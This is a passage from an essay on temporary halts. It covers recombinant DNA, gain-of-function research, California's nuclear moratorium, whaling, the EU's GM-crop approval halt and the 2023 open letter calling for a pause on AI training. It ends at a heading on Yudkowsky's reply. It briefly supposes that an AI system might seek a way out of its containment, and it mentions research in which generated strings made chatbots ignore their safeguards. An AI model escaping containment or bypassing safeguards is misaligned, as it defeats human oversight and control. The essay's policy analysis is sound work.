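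In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They usually copied the result inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting the materials for the same experiment.

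In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked researchers worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For the broader class of experiments that put fragments of animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. They conceded that their requests were based on potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

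The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and colleagues asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They also wanted an international meeting early the following year. Nobody had the power to enforce the deferral, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed.

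About 150 scientists and some lawyers met on schedule in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They knew little more about the hazards than Berg's committee had known seven months earlier, but most agreed that the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment.

NIH turned this idea into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at an open bench to the airlocks and sealed cabinets used for the deadliest pathogens. Riskier work also required biological containment, meaning bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Much of the tumour-virus research could go ahead under strict containment. The guidelines still barred some experiments, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins or giving microbes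 a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally and that could undermine medical treatment. They bound only NIH-funded researchers, though many others followed them.

The main test of the hazard came after the halt, in the late 1970s, when NIH scientists gave mice bacteria that carried DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. They found that DNA carried this way was far less likely to infect the mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules in stages as such evidence accumulated.

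In terms of the earlier calculation, the halt had a low q because it revealed little about whether the experiments were dangerous. It was worthwhile mainly because it gave scientists time to devise a less restrictive measure that would offer protection even if they were. A halt on AI training could end in the same way if developers devised containment that people trusted with a model of unknown danger. This may be harder than it was for the biologists, because an AI system, unlike a bacterium, might look for a way out of its containment.

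### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Some virologists make influenza viruses more harmful or more transmissible to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. After two groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for sixty days. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the halt lasted a year.

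The US government began a wider halt on 17 October 2014. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* attributes it to a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories. That summer, workers at the Centers for Disease Control were exposed to anthrax they believed was inactive, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research. They were relevant evidence that even well-funded laboratories make mistakes, but they did not show that this research had harmed anyone.

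The US health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) barred agencies from funding new projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Researchers could still test naturally occurring strains, unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible in these ways. Officials asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily, and Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that many were unsure how to proceed. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH eventually exempted about half of the roughly twenty projects it had stopped.

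According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, the halt would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy on the research. The government therefore decided when the halt would end. It also paid Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, for a long risk-benefit analysis and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for recommendations. In May 2016, the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research posed risks serious enough to need additional oversight.

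BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the process was expected to end in 2015. The health department adopted its policy in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Researchers who wanted to create a potential pandemic pathogen now had to convince an expert panel that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the question equally well. As with recombinant DNA, supervision replaced the halt while the scientific dispute continued. The review had not settled how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic, and published estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude.

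In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also ordered a suspension of federally funded research of this kind in the United States, at least until his science office replaced the existing policy, which it had 120 days to do. The order's supporters thought the earlier oversight was too weak, so they would not regard the 2017 reopening as a success.

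### Nuclear power in California

In June 1976, Californians voted on a ballot initiative that would have made new nuclear plants very hard to build. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative*, Congress would have had to repeal the $560 million limit on liability for a nuclear accident. Two-thirds of the state legislature would also have had to find, within five years, that comprehensive testing had shown the safety systems to be effective. Days before the vote, legislators passed milder laws, and voters rejected the initiative.

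One of those laws concerns high-level waste, chiefly spent fuel, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2* shows that the law bars new fission plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that a method of permanent disposal exists, has been demonstrated and has federal approval. The Commission must then report to the legislature, where either house has 100 legislative days to reject the finding. The law exempts four named reactors, which produced the same kind of waste as a new plant would, so it limited the growth of the problem but did not solve it.

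California's nuclear moratorium can end once the federal government approves a demonstrated method of disposing of spent fuel, even if no repository is open. *AB 2647* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, explains that the federal government should have begun taking spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a deep repository, but technical and legal problems, poor management and rising costs delayed the project, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. In E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026), two members of Congress from California complain that their colleagues still avoid the issue of permanent disposal. Finland has excavated a deep repository for its own spent fuel, but a foreign demonstration would not meet California's condition without federal approval.

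The Energy Commission did decide once, in January 1978, because the legislature had set a deadline for an initial finding, which was negative. When three utilities asked the Commission to reconsider, it answered that the finding was only advisory and that the law set no deadline for a final one. In the same answer, which Ryan (1978) forwarded to federal regulators in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, the Commission promised to keep monitoring the federal programme and predicted significant developments in the near future. That year it also rejected Sundesert, a proposed pair of desert reactors that had already cost a utility $100 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

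The grounds for California's nuclear moratorium are hard to classify as economic or safety-related. Federal law reserves nuclear safety for the federal government but lets states decide whether a power plant makes economic sense. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium because it accepted California's claim that the law's purpose was economic. Without a disposal method, spent fuel might fill a plant's storage pools and force it to shut down, which would make it a bad investment. Legislators worried about radiation would also have had good reason to give this explanation, since a safety law would probably have failed in court.

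The law is still in force. A proposal to repeal it failed in 2008 (Washington Examiner, *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*), and a bill to amend it died in January 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB305*, 2025). Another bill, AB 2647, would have ended the moratorium, but legislators changed it to require a study instead (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). Governor Newsom signed the amended bill in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026), so the Energy Commission will assess whether new plants could help the state reach its climate goals.

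The bill's author justifies the study by pointing to 2021 modelling by state agencies of how California could get all its electricity from zero-carbon sources. The agencies left out new nuclear plants because of the moratorium, although such plants would have met the definition of clean energy. As a result, the modelling could not show what the state might be losing by keeping the moratorium.

It is unclear how much difference repeal would make. A federal trial court found in 1980 that the utilities would revive their plans if they won their case. But Insurance Journal (2026) quotes the environmental lawyer Ralph Cavanagh as saying that no Californian utility has had "the slightest interest" in more plants this expensive and inflexible. Southern California Edison supported the 2026 study, but that does not show it would pay for a reactor.

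### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. In 1982, its member governments voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, members had struggled to agree on limits because the scientific information was too uncertain, and they also differed over whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better surveys could reduce the scientific uncertainty but would not resolve the ethical disagreement.

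The decision, as set out in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, refers only to the science. Members would keep the zero limits under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, they would assess the effects of these limits on whale stocks and consider other limits. The treaty also let any government exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1985) records that Japan asked for a footnote to make this explicit. Japan later withdrew its objection and continued to catch whales under scientific research permits. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

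By 1990, the IWC's Scientific Committee had assessed only some of the stocks. It estimated that the Antarctic had several hundred thousand minke whales and that gray whales along the Pacific coast of North America had recovered to about 20,000. But Antarctic blue whales remained at a tiny fraction of their original number. The assessment therefore supported continued protection for many stocks but gave little scientific reason for a zero catch limit on all of them.

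The Committee also designed the Revised Management Procedure, which uses a formula to calculate each stock's catch limit from past catches and survey counts. The formula allows fewer catches where the counts are less certain, and none if the stock appears to be below 54% of its size before whaling. The scientists tested it in hundred-year simulations of whale populations, including some in which the counts were badly wrong. The procedure was itself a precautionary measure, but much less restrictive than a permanent catch limit of zero.

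Members did not apply the formula. In 1992, 16 of the 28 governments present voted to require a monitoring scheme before any quotas. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reports that only Norway voted against, because it wanted the moratorium to end at once. In 1993, the members postponed adopting the formula, and the chairman of the Scientific Committee resigned in protest. They accepted it a year later, but the International Whaling Commission (1999) noted that they would not consider catch limits above zero until they had finished work on several other issues, including a system of inspectors and observers.

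Inspection was a reasonable demand because a formula is of little use if whalers falsify its inputs, and Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s that Soviet fleets had concealed well over 100,000 catches. But members who opposed all whaling had no reason to help finish the inspection scheme. In 1999, as in earlier years, the members also refused Japan's request for an interim allowance of 50 minke whales for coastal communities (International Whaling Commission, 2000). A compromise failed in 2010, after the International Whaling Commission (2010) had identified catch limits and international trade as the hardest issues. Japan tried again in 2018, lost by 41 votes to 27, and left the organisation the next year.

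The voting rule helps explain the result. Changing a catch limit requires three-quarters of the votes, and the 1982 text kept the limits at zero until members changed them. A little over a quarter of the members could therefore keep the moratorium in place indefinitely. If the zero limits had expired in 1990, its supporters would have needed three-quarters of the votes to renew it.

### Why two halts ended

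| Question | Recombinant DNA | Gain of function | Nuclear power in California | Commercial whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Plausible spread of new genes through a gut bacterium | Accidents at federal laboratories | No permanent disposal method for waste | Uncertain data on stocks, and moral disagreement |
| Scope | Two types of experiment, worldwide | New federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | New fission plants | All commercial catches, except by states that objected |
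| Exit condition | Better evaluation or adequate containment | A new federal policy | A demonstrated and federally approved disposal method | A reassessment, followed by a vote |
| Burden of proof | Mainly on researchers | On researchers seeking an exception | On those who want to build | On those who want to hunt |
| Search for evidence | Requested of NIH, but mostly later | Commissioned by the government | Left largely to federal agencies | By the Scientific Committee |
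| Lesser measure | Graded containment, adopted | Review of each risky project, adopted | Long-term storage, insufficient under the law | Cautious catch limits, accepted but unused |

One possible explanation is that a halt ends when the people it stops can meet the exit condition themselves and a named body must decide whether they have. The recombinant DNA halt fits this fairly well. Biologists could improve containment, and participants at the scheduled Asilomar meeting could judge their proposals, although they had no legal duty to decide. California's continuing nuclear moratorium also fits, because a utility cannot approve a waste disposal method on the federal government's behalf.

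The gain-of-function pause ended even though virologists could not write the new federal policy on which its end depended. A duty to decide is also not enough to end a halt. California's Energy Commission had such a duty in 1978 and found that the condition for lifting the halt had not been met, while the IWC's members had promised only to consider catch limits other than zero. Scientists from whaling countries helped supply the surveys and develop the formula for setting catch limits, but the majority of members could always ask for something more.

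A better explanation for all four cases is whether the people who control whether a halt ends want it to end. Berg and his colleagues wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments, and NIH wanted to fund useful virus research. Many governments in the IWC want whaling to stop for good. Federal officials have their own reasons to solve the waste problem, but ending California's moratorium is hardly one of them. This explanation risks being circular if we infer what people wanted from what they did. To avoid that, one can ask at the start of a halt who would lose if it never ended, and whether those people have any control over ending it.

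A halt controlled by people who want to resume the activity may end too early. The biologists resumed work before anyone had done the polyoma experiment, so they did not know that its result would be reassuring. If AI companies could end a training halt on their own judgment, a quick end would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

Four hand-picked cases can't establish any of these explanations. The two halts that ended concerned research, mostly in the United States, while the two that lasted concerned established industries. A yes-or-no characteristic assigned to each case by coin toss would match all four outcomes one time in sixteen, so anyone who checks a few dozen characteristics should expect a couple to match by chance. The cases are also famous, and people remember a halt more easily if it worked unusually well or lasted unusually long.

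These cases are more informative about delay. Only the halt requested in the 1974 letter ended roughly on schedule. The halt on bird flu research was planned for sixty days but lasted a year, and the gain-of-function review finished about two years late. The IWC's deadline for reassessment passed 36 years ago. In California, the developments that the Energy Commission expected in the near future have still not met the condition for lifting the halt after 48 years.

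Even so, a long halt need not be permanent. New Jersey is the sixth American state in a decade to repeal its nuclear moratorium completely, according to Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*. The state's 1973 law required a waste disposal plan that met federal standards. The governor's office called this a standard "that cannot be met", according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. The new law lets the state's environment department approve a plant if its waste storage is safe and meets federal rules. Legislators therefore ended the halt after half a century by replacing a condition that nobody had met. Estimating how often temporary halts become permanent would require a list of all the halts that began as temporary, including short, forgotten ones.

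## The European halt on approving genetically modified crops, 1998 to 2006

From October 1998 until May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, although no law forbade them. GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered, for example so that maize produces a toxin against the insects that eat it. In 2006, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled that the halt was a procedural delay rather than a food safety measure, and that the delay broke trade law.

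### How approvals stopped

Under EU law, nobody could sell a GM crop without approval. The authorities could therefore keep new GM crops off the market by not answering applications, without having to vote for a ban.

To get a genetically modified (GM) crop approved, a company applied in one EU country, whose authority assessed the crop. If another government objected, the European Commission drafted a decision, and national officials and then ministers voted on it. If the ministers did not act within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt its draft. According to the *Executive Summary of the First Submission of the United States* (2004), filed by the US trade representative's office, the EU had approved more than ten GM products in this way by October 1998.

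In June 1999, the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would allow no new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and traceability (records that follow a product from seed to shop). According to edie's *EU*, an environmental news report, they did this to restore public confidence and apply the precautionary principle. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden made a separate statement.

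The five governments had 30 of the 87 votes among ministers, and 26 were enough to block a majority. This should only have delayed approvals, because the Commission could still adopt its own drafts when ministers were deadlocked. In practice, the Commission let applications wait. According to InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, the panel found that acts or omissions by the five governments, the Commission or both had prevented approvals. The halt therefore required no common decision, only that somebody at each stage did not take the next step.

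Public distrust and a gap in the rules triggered the halt, not a finding that a particular crop was dangerous. The condition for ending it was therefore new rules on traceability and labelling. Traceability has some precautionary value because it helps authorities withdraw a product that later proves harmful, but neither it nor a label shows whether a crop is safe. A company could not have ended the halt with better safety data, but the governments that demanded the new rules could help pass them, which made this condition much easier to meet than California's condition for new nuclear plants.

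The EU adopted a stricter directive on releasing GM organisms in 2001. The rules on labelling, traceability and GM food were not in place until late 2003, according to *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, an analysis for the American Society of International Law. In February 2003, David Byrne, the commissioner for health, argued that approvals could restart because ministers had already agreed on the labelling and traceability rules. Times Higher Education's *GMO opponents argue against lifting of EU moratorium* (2003) reports that Germany, France, Greece, Belgium, Luxembourg and Austria refused to resume approvals until the rules were law. This was the condition the five ministers had stated in 1999.

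The Commission resumed approvals in May 2004 with an insect-resistant sweet maize, after ministers had again failed to agree. It had had the power to approve crops in such cases throughout the halt.

### Whether there was a moratorium

The United States, Canada and Argentina began their complaint in May 2003. Together they grew 80% of the world's GM crops, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*. They challenged only how the authorities had applied the EU's approval law, not the law itself, so the panel never had to decide whether a government may require approval before sale.

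The EU's lawyers denied that any moratorium existed. They argued that regulators had delayed each application for its own reasons, because they needed more data or were considering new research. This position was awkward because European politicians had talked publicly about the moratorium for years. Just Food's *EU* quotes the German agriculture minister, Renate Künast, explaining in early 2003 when "the moratorium" would be lifted.

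The panel found a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, meaning that it applied to every pending application although nobody had formally adopted it. According to Peck (2006), in *Summary of the WTO Interim Report in EC-Biotech*, the panel found the five governments' declaration especially persuasive. The Commission still maintained that Europe had never banned safe GM products and pointed to more than 30 approvals, but that total does not show how many applications were approved in the disputed years.

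Because nobody had announced the halt, it was also hard to establish that it had ended. The EU argued that even if there had been a moratorium, it was over, so the panel had nothing to decide. The panel replied that it could rule on a measure that had ceased after the case began. In its final report, it recommended that the EU bring the moratorium into line with trade law "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. The panel's reason was that the moratorium might return. The lawyer Sungjoon Cho objects to this reasoning in ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. Any measure that has ended might return, so a panel could always justify a recommendation this way.

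### A delay, not a safety measure

The SPS Agreement, the WTO's treaty on food safety, sets different duties for restrictions and approval procedures. A government that restricts a food to protect health must normally base the restriction on a risk assessment, unless it can rely on Article 5.7, the exception for provisional measures. Governments must also complete their approval procedures "without undue delay".

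The panel accepted that the EU's approval law was a safety measure under the agreement. It held that the moratorium was not, because it imposed no requirement on the crops and was only a decision to delay the final step of the approval procedure. The duty to assess risks therefore did not apply to the moratorium, and the EU had not breached that duty. The panel also did not have to decide whether the moratorium met the conditions for a provisional measure.

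Several lawyers found this reasoning strange. Cho argues that the moratorium was simply the approval law being applied, so the panel could have treated both as safety measures. The panel would then have had to examine whether any risk assessment supported the halt, and its classification let it avoid that laborious task. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, goes further and describes the halt as a substantive ban on marketing all GM products, which the panel treated as a mere procedural delay.

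For a seed company, the halt had the same effect as a ban, because the company could not sell its new maize in 2001. I think the panel's distinction is still useful, because a refusal and a delay call for different remedies. A court can examine a regulator's reasons for refusing an application, but if the regulator has never answered, there are no reasons to examine and the obvious remedy is to make it answer.

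The classification creates a bad incentive to stall. A government that openly suspends a product has to show a risk assessment or satisfy Article 5.7, while one that leaves applications undecided has to justify only the delay. Europe could not justify four years of delay, but a government that stalled for one year might well avoid an adverse ruling.

### Why the delay was undue

The agreement does not define when a delay becomes too long. The EU pointed to the Biosafety Protocol, a treaty on trade in GM organisms, which normally gives governments 270 days to decide on an import but lets them take longer if they need more information. The EU's lawyers said the delays had arisen from the need for more information.

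The panel accepted that regulators may take the time they reasonably need to examine a crop, including time to study new evidence. It did not accept that they could suspend all decisions because the science was still developing or because they were waiting for better legislation. If a general wish for caution were enough, a government could postpone a decision forever, and the duty to reach one would mean nothing. The panel also examined the applications individually, and *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, a comment from Global Farmer Network, which favours GM crops, reports undue delay in 24 of 27.

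The EU did not have to approve anything as a result. The Oakland Institute, a campaign group on the other side of the dispute, stresses that the duty was to reach a decision, and that other moratoria might be justifiable. A reasoned refusal would have ended the delay, although the complainants could then have challenged the refusal. Officials could also have approved a crop for a limited time or with conditions. The precautionary principle is compatible with any of these decisions, but the EU made none of them during the halt.

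### The national bans

Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had also imposed a total of nine bans on particular crops that the EU had already approved. These were open prohibitions, and the panel readily classed them as safety measures. The EU defended them as provisional measures under Article 5.7 and lost on all nine.

The panel reasoned that Article 5.7 applies only when the evidence is too weak for an adequate risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed these crops before approval and found the risk acceptable. When Austria banned T25 maize in April 2000, the Commission sent Austria's evidence to the responsible committee, which answered in November that nothing in it changed the assessment. The panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient, so Austria's ban had to rest on a risk assessment. The existing assessments had found no evidence that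 T25 was riskier than ordinary maize.

Austria had cited laboratory studies against another maize, MON 810. In one, monarch butterfly caterpillars ate pollen from a different variety of insect-resistant maize. In another, lacewings, which prey on crop pests, drank a liquid containing the toxin. The panel did not count the studies as risk assessments because they described possible harm without estimating how likely it was in a field. The researchers had said much the same and called for field trials. But growing the maize widely enough to measure the harm could have caused harm, which may be a good reason to start with smaller trials.

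A weakness of the panel's reading of Article 5.7 is that it treats attempting an assessment as proof that scientists know enough, when the attempt is often how they discover how little they know. In 2008, in a later round of the dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body took the more flexible view that a state may act provisionally if new evidence from a respected source makes it doubtful that the older evidence still supports an objective assessment. Some of the national bans might have fared better under that test. The ban on T25 probably would not have, since the committee had already considered Austria's new evidence and rejected it.

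The panel also held that if a government imposes one restriction for two independent reasons, the SPS Agreement applies only to the extent that the restriction is meant to protect health. A ban based on ethical objections needs no risk assessment, although it must still satisfy other trade rules. A government may therefore find it easier under WTO law to ban meat on religious grounds than to ban it because it might be poisonous.

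### The question the panel left open

The EU argued that the precautionary principle had become a general principle of international law, which the panel should use in reading the agreement. The United States replied that precaution was only an "approach", with too many versions to guide a state's actions. The panel's report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), observed that no international court had recognised the principle as general law. Many treaties contained it, but most of them concerned the environment, and legal scholars were divided. The panel declined to decide the question because "prudence suggests" leaving such a complex issue alone if the case does not depend on it.

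The panel also set aside the Biosafety Protocol, because none of the three complainants was a party to it. Critics thought this was too quick. The protocol deals in detail with how to assess GM organisms, and in an earlier dispute over shrimp the Appellate Body had drawn on environmental treaties that did not bind every party to the dispute. The panel said it had considered the protocol's provisions and did not find it necessary or appropriate to rely on them, but gave little further explanation. In the blog post *Panel Report on EU-Biotech*, Cho called the panel's report politically savvy but legally ambivalent.

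The panel's restraint is easier to defend on the precautionary principle than on the protocol. The Appellate Body had avoided the same question in the first beef hormones case in 1998, when it also held that the principle could not by itself excuse a breach of the agreement. A ruling for the EU on that question would therefore have helped the panel to interpret words such as "undue", but it is hard to see how even then those words could have covered a halt on all decisions. By ruling, three trade panellists would have settled a dispute among states and scholars, probably without changing the result of the case.

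The EU did not appeal. Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs deemed to have been against multilateral trade* reported one reaction from the European side, that the interim report was "largely of historical interest" because approvals had already resumed.

### Unanswered applications and AI

No WTO rule of this kind governs AI training, so if a government never answered a developer's request to train a model, the developer would have to rely on that country's own law. The panel also did not say whether GM crops were safe or whether Europe had gained anything by waiting, so its ruling is not evidence that halts are unscientific or useless.

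The European case is relevant to AI wherever a law requires approval before training. An authority under such a law could stop all frontier training without any legislator voting for a halt. It might do so because its leaders wanted a halt, or because it had too few qualified evaluators to review the applications. Either way, the halt would have no stated trigger or exit condition, and the authority could deny, as the EU did, that there was a moratorium.

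A deadline would help, but legislators would have to choose what happens when it passes. Automatic approval would let a dangerous training run begin because an office was short of staff. Automatic refusal would be safer and would give the developer a decision to contest, but it would let an authority that wanted a ban go on doing nothing. Legislators could instead require the authority to state, at the deadline, what evidence was missing and how the developer could supply it. If the authority could not name any missing evidence, the developer would have good grounds to ask a court for a decision.

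## The 2023 call for a six-month pause on training

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their largest models for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technology, collected more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Despite this public support, the pause never took place, whereas European governments had halted GM crop approvals without announcing it.

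### The terms of the letter

The letter, dated 22 March 2023, called for a pause on "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", a language model OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The pause was to begin at once, include "all key actors" and be public and verifiable. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange the pause quickly.

Most AI work could have continued during the pause. Companies could have kept selling their existing models, and researchers could have kept making those models safer, more accurate and easier to understand. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) add that very few developers were able to train anything larger than GPT-4.

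During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Developers were also to help governments set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make companies liable for harm. Nobody was assigned to bring these groups together. The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, but before it Berg and his colleagues had asked a specific agency for guidelines and said when the meeting should take place.

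It was also unclear which models the pause covered. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful", and one model may be better than GPT-4 at writing code while another is better at answering medical questions. The FAQs suggest training computation as a proxy but give no threshold. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to rely on outsiders' estimates. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

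The end of the pause was vaguer still, because "at least 6 months" set only a minimum. In April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described a pause that would last until developers had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. By September, according to The Decoder, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, wanted more powerful models held back until they could meet agreed safety standards. Within six months, the proposal had changed from a pause with a minimum length to one that depended on a condition that might take any length of time to meet.

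### Law and enforcement

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted that companies and universities may decide for themselves how fast to work on AI. But in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by Brookings, he objected to the letter's fallback proposal, a moratorium imposed by the US government.

Villasenor argued that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to order a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, is supposed to protect competition, but a moratorium would make competitors stop and restart training together. Congress has broad but limited power to regulate commerce. A moratorium might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. Villasenor saw a good but untested argument that a company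 has a constitutional right to train a large model on data it has obtained lawfully.

The first of these objections is stronger against an agency acting alone than against Congress, which could pass a new statute. The constitutional argument looks weaker against a limit on computation, because such a limit restricts how much a company may process, not what it may read. No government imposed the moratorium, so no court had to rule on these objections.

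Villasenor expected the government to rely on companies to certify their own compliance, and he doubted that it could even list everyone who would have to. He thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect unless a whistleblower came forward. Data and computing power, unlike uranium and centrifuges, are easy to get and have many innocent uses.

But few organisations can assemble enough chips for a frontier run, and *Policymaking in the Pause* adds that the chips come from only a few suppliers. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, quotes Tegmark as saying that the largest facilities can be detected from space. An inspector could find a building that way, but would need records or access to learn whether the chips inside were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Villasenor probably overestimated how hard it would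 be to identify the companies, but he was right that the government had no way to check what they did.

Villasenor also asked what size of model would be forbidden and who would measure it. President Biden's October 2023 order showed that officials could set a numerical threshold. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but did not prohibit such runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold also did not resolve Villasenor's worry about loopholes, since better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation.

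Villasenor predicted that as the six months ran out, some people would want to extend the moratorium, some to lift it and others to replace it with different rules, and that companies would be unable to plan in the meantime. An agreed exit condition would have made this less likely.

Like many early critics, he also objected that a halt in one country would benefit the others. The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. This answer works only if the pause ends after six months, which the letter did not promise.

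*Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thought that only governments could enforce a pause and that they should not halt technologies they do not understand. Under the precautionary principle, that lack of understanding can be a reason to act. Meyer also reports that two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, objected that a pause would do nothing about existing harms such as leaks of personal data. They were right, but a halt that covered existing models would have been far more restrictive.

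### Too short to learn anything

The institute conceded in its FAQs that the work it had listed would take longer than six months. *Policymaking in the Pause* argues that a pause would still help, because the technology would not advance while governments caught up. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected the pause to have little direct effect and valued it almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent.

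In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that even a longer pause would teach people little. She reasoned that researchers make AI safer by trying ideas on real models and correcting what fails, and that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She described the years before 2020 as an earlier "pause", when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study and produced theories that mostly turned out to be of little use.

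Her history is a good argument for having capable models to study. But in the spring of 2023, researchers had one they had barely begun to examine. That July, for example, a group led from Carnegie Mellon University showed that automatically generated strings of characters could make several leading chatbots ignore their safeguards. The group did this without a pause, so a pause would only have ensured that such findings came before the next model. In terms of the earlier calculation, q was fairly high for questions about GPT-4 but low for whether its successor would be safe.

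### Accumulated hardware

Belrose also objected that the letter would not have stopped anyone from designing better chips. During a long pause, chips would improve while models did not, and when the pause ended, developers could suddenly train much stronger models. The unused computing capacity that builds up in the meantime is called a hardware overhang. She noted that the computation a buyer gets per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause. A sudden jump would leave researchers little time to study the models in between, and she thought almost all the danger of losing control of AI came from such jumps.

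Over six months, the same rate gives an improvement of about 15% (a factor of 2^(0.5/2.5)). Developers might also use the time to buy more chips. Frontier training runs were growing roughly fourfold a year, so if computing capacity had kept growing at that rate during the pause, the first runs afterward might have been about twice as large as the last ones before it. By comparison, *Policymaking in the Pause* estimates that GPT-4 took about seventy times as much computation as GPT-3. The overhang objection is therefore weak against a pause that ends after six months, but much stronger against the open-ended pause that the institute later described.

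Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, examined several hundred graphs of technical progress for *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* (2023) and found no good example of overhang. The closest was the land speed record, which rose little between 1939 and 1963, then rose rapidly when drivers began to use jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime.

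Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. A halt drives away investors and skilled staff, and chipmakers that lose a major customer may improve their chips more slowly. Governments also seldom lift a temporary ban completely. This last reason will not reassure anyone who fears that a moratorium will become a prohibition, because it assumes that the halt never fully ends.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that, even if an overhang is likely, people who mention it may be making different arguments. Some mean that a pause would do more harm than good, others only that it would help less than it seems. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, took a position compatible with the second in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He thought a US moratorium on training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day would probably be good even if chip production continued.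 But he wanted it to last until there was a convincing scientific way to put a limit on the risks, rather than until a set date.

### Yudkowsky's reply
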